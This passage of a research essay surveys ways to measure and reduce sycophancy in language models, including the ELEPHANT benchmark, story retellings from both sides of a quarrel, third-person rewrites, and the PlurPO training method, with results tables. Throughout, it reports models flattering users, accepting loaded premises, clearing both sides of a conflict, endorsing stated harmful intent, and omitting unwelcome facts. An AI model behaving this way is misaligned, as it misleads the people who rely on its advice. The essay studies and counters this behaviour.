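*ELEPHANT* includes 3,777 statements with questionable assumptions, such as "I still believe he was my soulmate". The 11 models failed to challenge the assumption 86 percent of the time, and GPT-5 had the highest failure rate, at 95 percent. GPT-5 did comparatively well on conflicts between two people, which is another sign that progress on one form of sycophancy is weak evidence of progress on the others.

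Direct training also did little to stop a model from accepting the user's framing. Cheng, Yu and colleagues used DPO to train Llama 3 8B on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which showed the unwanted behavior. They preferred whichever response matched the human reply in showing or lacking that behavior. On open-ended advice, this moved the model's rate of validation from 59 points above the human rate to 12 points below it, but the gap for accepting the user's framing went from 30 points to 32.

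Their explanation is that validation depends largely on wording, while challenging a premise requires understanding the situation. This seems right, and it suggests that the lack of suitable swaps is only part of the difficulty. Even with labeled pairs, a small model may be unable to tell which premises deserve a challenge.

Training for truthfulness doesn't solve the problem either. A version of Llama 70B adjusted to be more truthful validated users much less often, but it accepted questionable assumptions 90 percent of the time, up from 81 percent.

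### Retelling a quarrel from the other side

A person describing a quarrel also conveys a stance, but it runs through the whole account, so replacing a single sentence with its opposite can't reverse it. The account includes what the narrator noticed and how they interpreted it, and it may leave out what they did first.

Cheng, Yu and colleagues instead reversed the whole story. They used GPT-4o to retell 1,591 Reddit posts from the other person's side, choosing posts whose readers had judged the poster not at fault. They asked each model for a one-word verdict on the narrator. A consistent model should clear one narrator and blame the other.

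On average, the models cleared both narrators in 48 percent of the pairs. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash did so in 15 percent, GPT-4o in 40 percent, and Llama 3 8B in 68 percent. Because the test compares a model's verdicts with each other, the model doesn't have to match Reddit's moral judgments. The test could still penalize a model whose unbiased judgment is that neither person did anything wrong, since it can only rule for or against the narrator.

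This is a stance swap on a larger scale. Suppose Ben wronged Ann, and a reward model gives *a* points for blaming the right person and *b* points for siding with the narrator. The margin in favor of blaming Ben is *a* − *b* when Ben tells the story and *a* + *b* when Ann does. As with a swapped guess, a paired-margin penalty would push *b* toward zero. But this swap also requires rewriting the responses, because "you were wrong" in Ben's version becomes "he was wrong" in Ann's.

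But the retold posts have to keep the same facts, and often they don't. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Alexis Wang, 2026) found that 52 percent of them had lost important details. Keeping only the faithful retellings lowered the measured rate of moral sycophancy by 13 percentage points.

Errors like these would be more harmful in training than in testing. If each version makes its narrator look better by d points on the merits, the margins become a − b − d and a + b + d. The penalty is then zero at b = −d, so the reward model learns to penalize the narrator. Some skepticism may be justified, since people tend to describe quarrels in their own favor, but it would be a mistake if the details were missing only because of the rewriting.

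#### Taking the user out of the story

Another option is to rewrite the post in the third person, which keeps the events the same but makes the user seem uninvolved. This reduced how often GPT-4o validated both narrators from 69 to 29 percent. The verdicts barely changed, with GPT-4o clearing both narrators in 35 percent of pairs, down from 40, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama doing so in 68 percent, up from 67.

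So the sympathetic wording seems to depend on the user being one of the people in the quarrel, but most of the double acquittals don't seem to. Many of these acquittals may come from accepting whichever account is in the prompt, even a stranger's. A reward model trained to ignore who the user is would not correct that. This interpretation is tentative, because the models may have guessed that the user was the narrator. Cheng, Yu and colleagues noticed that Qwen and DeepSeek sometimes answered third-person advice requests with "you".

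### Pushback, profiles and missing facts

Objections during a conversation are a borderline case. "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" expresses a stance on the assistant's last answer and has a coherent opposite, "Yes, that's right". A developer can swap one for the other, keep the earlier conversation fixed, and mark the correct answer as chosen in both versions. Yao and colleagues also sent models a neutral follow-up, "Please give your final answer", which could serve as the version without a stance.

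Pressure over many turns is much harder to reverse with a stance swap, because each of the assistant's replies responds to what the user has just said. If a developer changes the user's second message, the assistant's next reply and the rest of the conversation may no longer make sense. The developer can regenerate everything after the change, but then the final responses no longer share the same context. Swapping one objection at a time avoids this but can miss the assistant's gradual retreat when each concession looks reasonable.

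An assistant may infer what a user wants to hear from stored memory. Suppose a saved profile mentions that the user runs a cattle farm, and the user asks whether eating less beef would help the climate. The user hasn't stated an opinion, but the assistant could guess one from the profile. Replacing "runs a cattle farm" with "volunteers for a vegan charity" would reverse that guess, but it would also change the user's livelihood, which may matter for other advice.

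The hint can also come from an ordinary request. *Sycophantic Praise* used earlier turns, such as a request for help with a group theory syllabus, to suggest that a user was a mathematician. A developer could swap one such detail at a time and penalize changes in the margin only on questions where the detail is irrelevant. Finding those questions would take a lot of careful labeling.

Stance swaps also can't represent some sycophantic omissions. Suppose a user who loves a house asks for a summary of the surveyor's report, which mentions serious damp. A sycophantic summary leaves out the damp. If the user says they love the house, a developer can change the prompt to say they hope to find a reason to back out, then check whether the reward margin between a complete summary and an incomplete one changes. If the user never mentions their feelings, the prompt contains no stance for the developer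 to swap.

The swap also fails if both responses in the pair leave out the damp, because the margin then doesn't show whether the reward model values mentioning it. A better approach is to delete the unwelcome fact from a complete summary and mark the complete version as chosen, though someone still has to know which facts matter. *ELEPHANT*'s measure of indirectness comes closest to covering omission, but it detects vague advice rather than missing information.

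### Letting other people judge the response

All of these edits change the prompt or the responses. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) instead changes who judges the response. Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues argue there that assistants side with users partly because training ignores everyone else the advice affects.

For each prompt, their method (PlurPO) works as follows:

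1. A frozen copy of the model lists people with a stake in the situation and keeps the three most relevant. For a user who wants to write conference reviews with AI, these are the papers' authors, the conference's area chair and the user's partner.
2. The model being trained writes ten responses. Some answer the user directly, some take the perspective of one of the other people, and some respond to a third-person version of the prompt.
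3. The frozen copy classifies each response as endorsing the user or pushing back. It then simulates whether each of the three people, and the user, would accept or veto that verdict.
4. A response that everyone accepts becomes the chosen one in a pair with a response that someone vetoed.

The researchers trained the assistant directly on these pairs, using a variant of DPO that also raises the probability of the chosen response. The same pairs could be used to train a reward model.

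They trained four models on prompts from each of four datasets separately. The table gives the paper's main results, which appear to be averages over the four models. The ideal value in every row is zero.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| General advice: distance from the human endorsement rate, in points | 17.8 | 8.0 |
| Statements of intent to cause harm: model endorses the action | 34.4% | 3.4% |
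| Conflicts where Reddit blamed the poster: model clears the poster | 75.0% | 34.1% |
| Conflicts told from both sides: model clears both narrators | 62.9% | 26.6% |

These are large improvements, and the method needs no correct answers or human labels for its training prompts. But the trained Qwen3-8B blamed more posters whom Reddit had cleared. On conflicts told from both sides, it blamed both narrators about as often as it cleared both, so its remaining errors there did not lean strongly in either direction.

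The result on general advice is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers tuned the method's settings to match the human endorsement rate on other questions from the same dataset. Qwen3-8B's endorsement rate fell from 83 percent after the first round of training to 70 after the second and 45 after the third, and the researchers suspect further rounds would lower it more. Nothing in the objective would stop the decline at the human rate. They used the same settings on the other three datasets without further tuning, so those results are stronger evidence.

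As an odd side effect, the trained model also sometimes wrote as a person in the story and described that person's hurt feelings. This happened in 27 percent of responses to statements of harmful intent, and an extra round of training reduced it to 5 percent.

#### Why neutrality is not enough

For comparison, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained a model to prefer responses that neither endorse nor criticize the user. On statements of harmful intent, this neutral model took a clear position only 0.6 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for PlurPO. When a user admitted to cheating on a girlfriend, its response validated the user's feelings and did not address the cheating. It also accepted users' framing and validated their emotions significantly more often than the PlurPO model.

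A reward model that preferred noncommittal sympathy for every user would be perfectly stance-invariant, but neither side of a quarrel would learn whether they should apologize.

PlurPO also has gaps. Its simulated people respond only to whether the assistant endorses the user or pushes back, so they cannot object to excessive praise or a missing fact. If a false belief affects only the user, there may be no one to veto a response that endorses it. If the simulated user rejects all criticism while the others reject every endorsement, no response satisfies everyone and the prompt produces no training pair.

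### What could replace the swap

| Form of sycophancy | What a stance swap lacks | Counterfactual that could express it |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsing a suggested answer or stated opinion | Nothing | Swap or remove the stance |
| Emotional validation and avoidance of criticism | A stance, unless the user asks for reassurance | Keep the prompt and change how validating or direct the response is; swap any request for reassurance |
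| Accepting a false or loaded premise | A coherent opposite | Reword the question neutrally, where a neutral version exists |
| Siding with the narrator of a quarrel | A simple opposite | Retell the whole story from the other side, or simulate the other person's judgment |
| Giving in over several turns | A coherent opposite, once later messages depend on earlier ones | Swap one objection and keep the earlier conversation fixed |
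| Catering to views inferred from memory or a profile | An identifiable stance | Swap one detail at a time, on questions where it is irrelevant |
| Leaving out unwelcome facts | Often a stance, and a difference if both responses omit the fact | Delete the fact from a complete response and mark the complete one as chosen |
| Praising every user | A difference between the two versions | Change the quality of the user's contribution, or remove the praise from the response |
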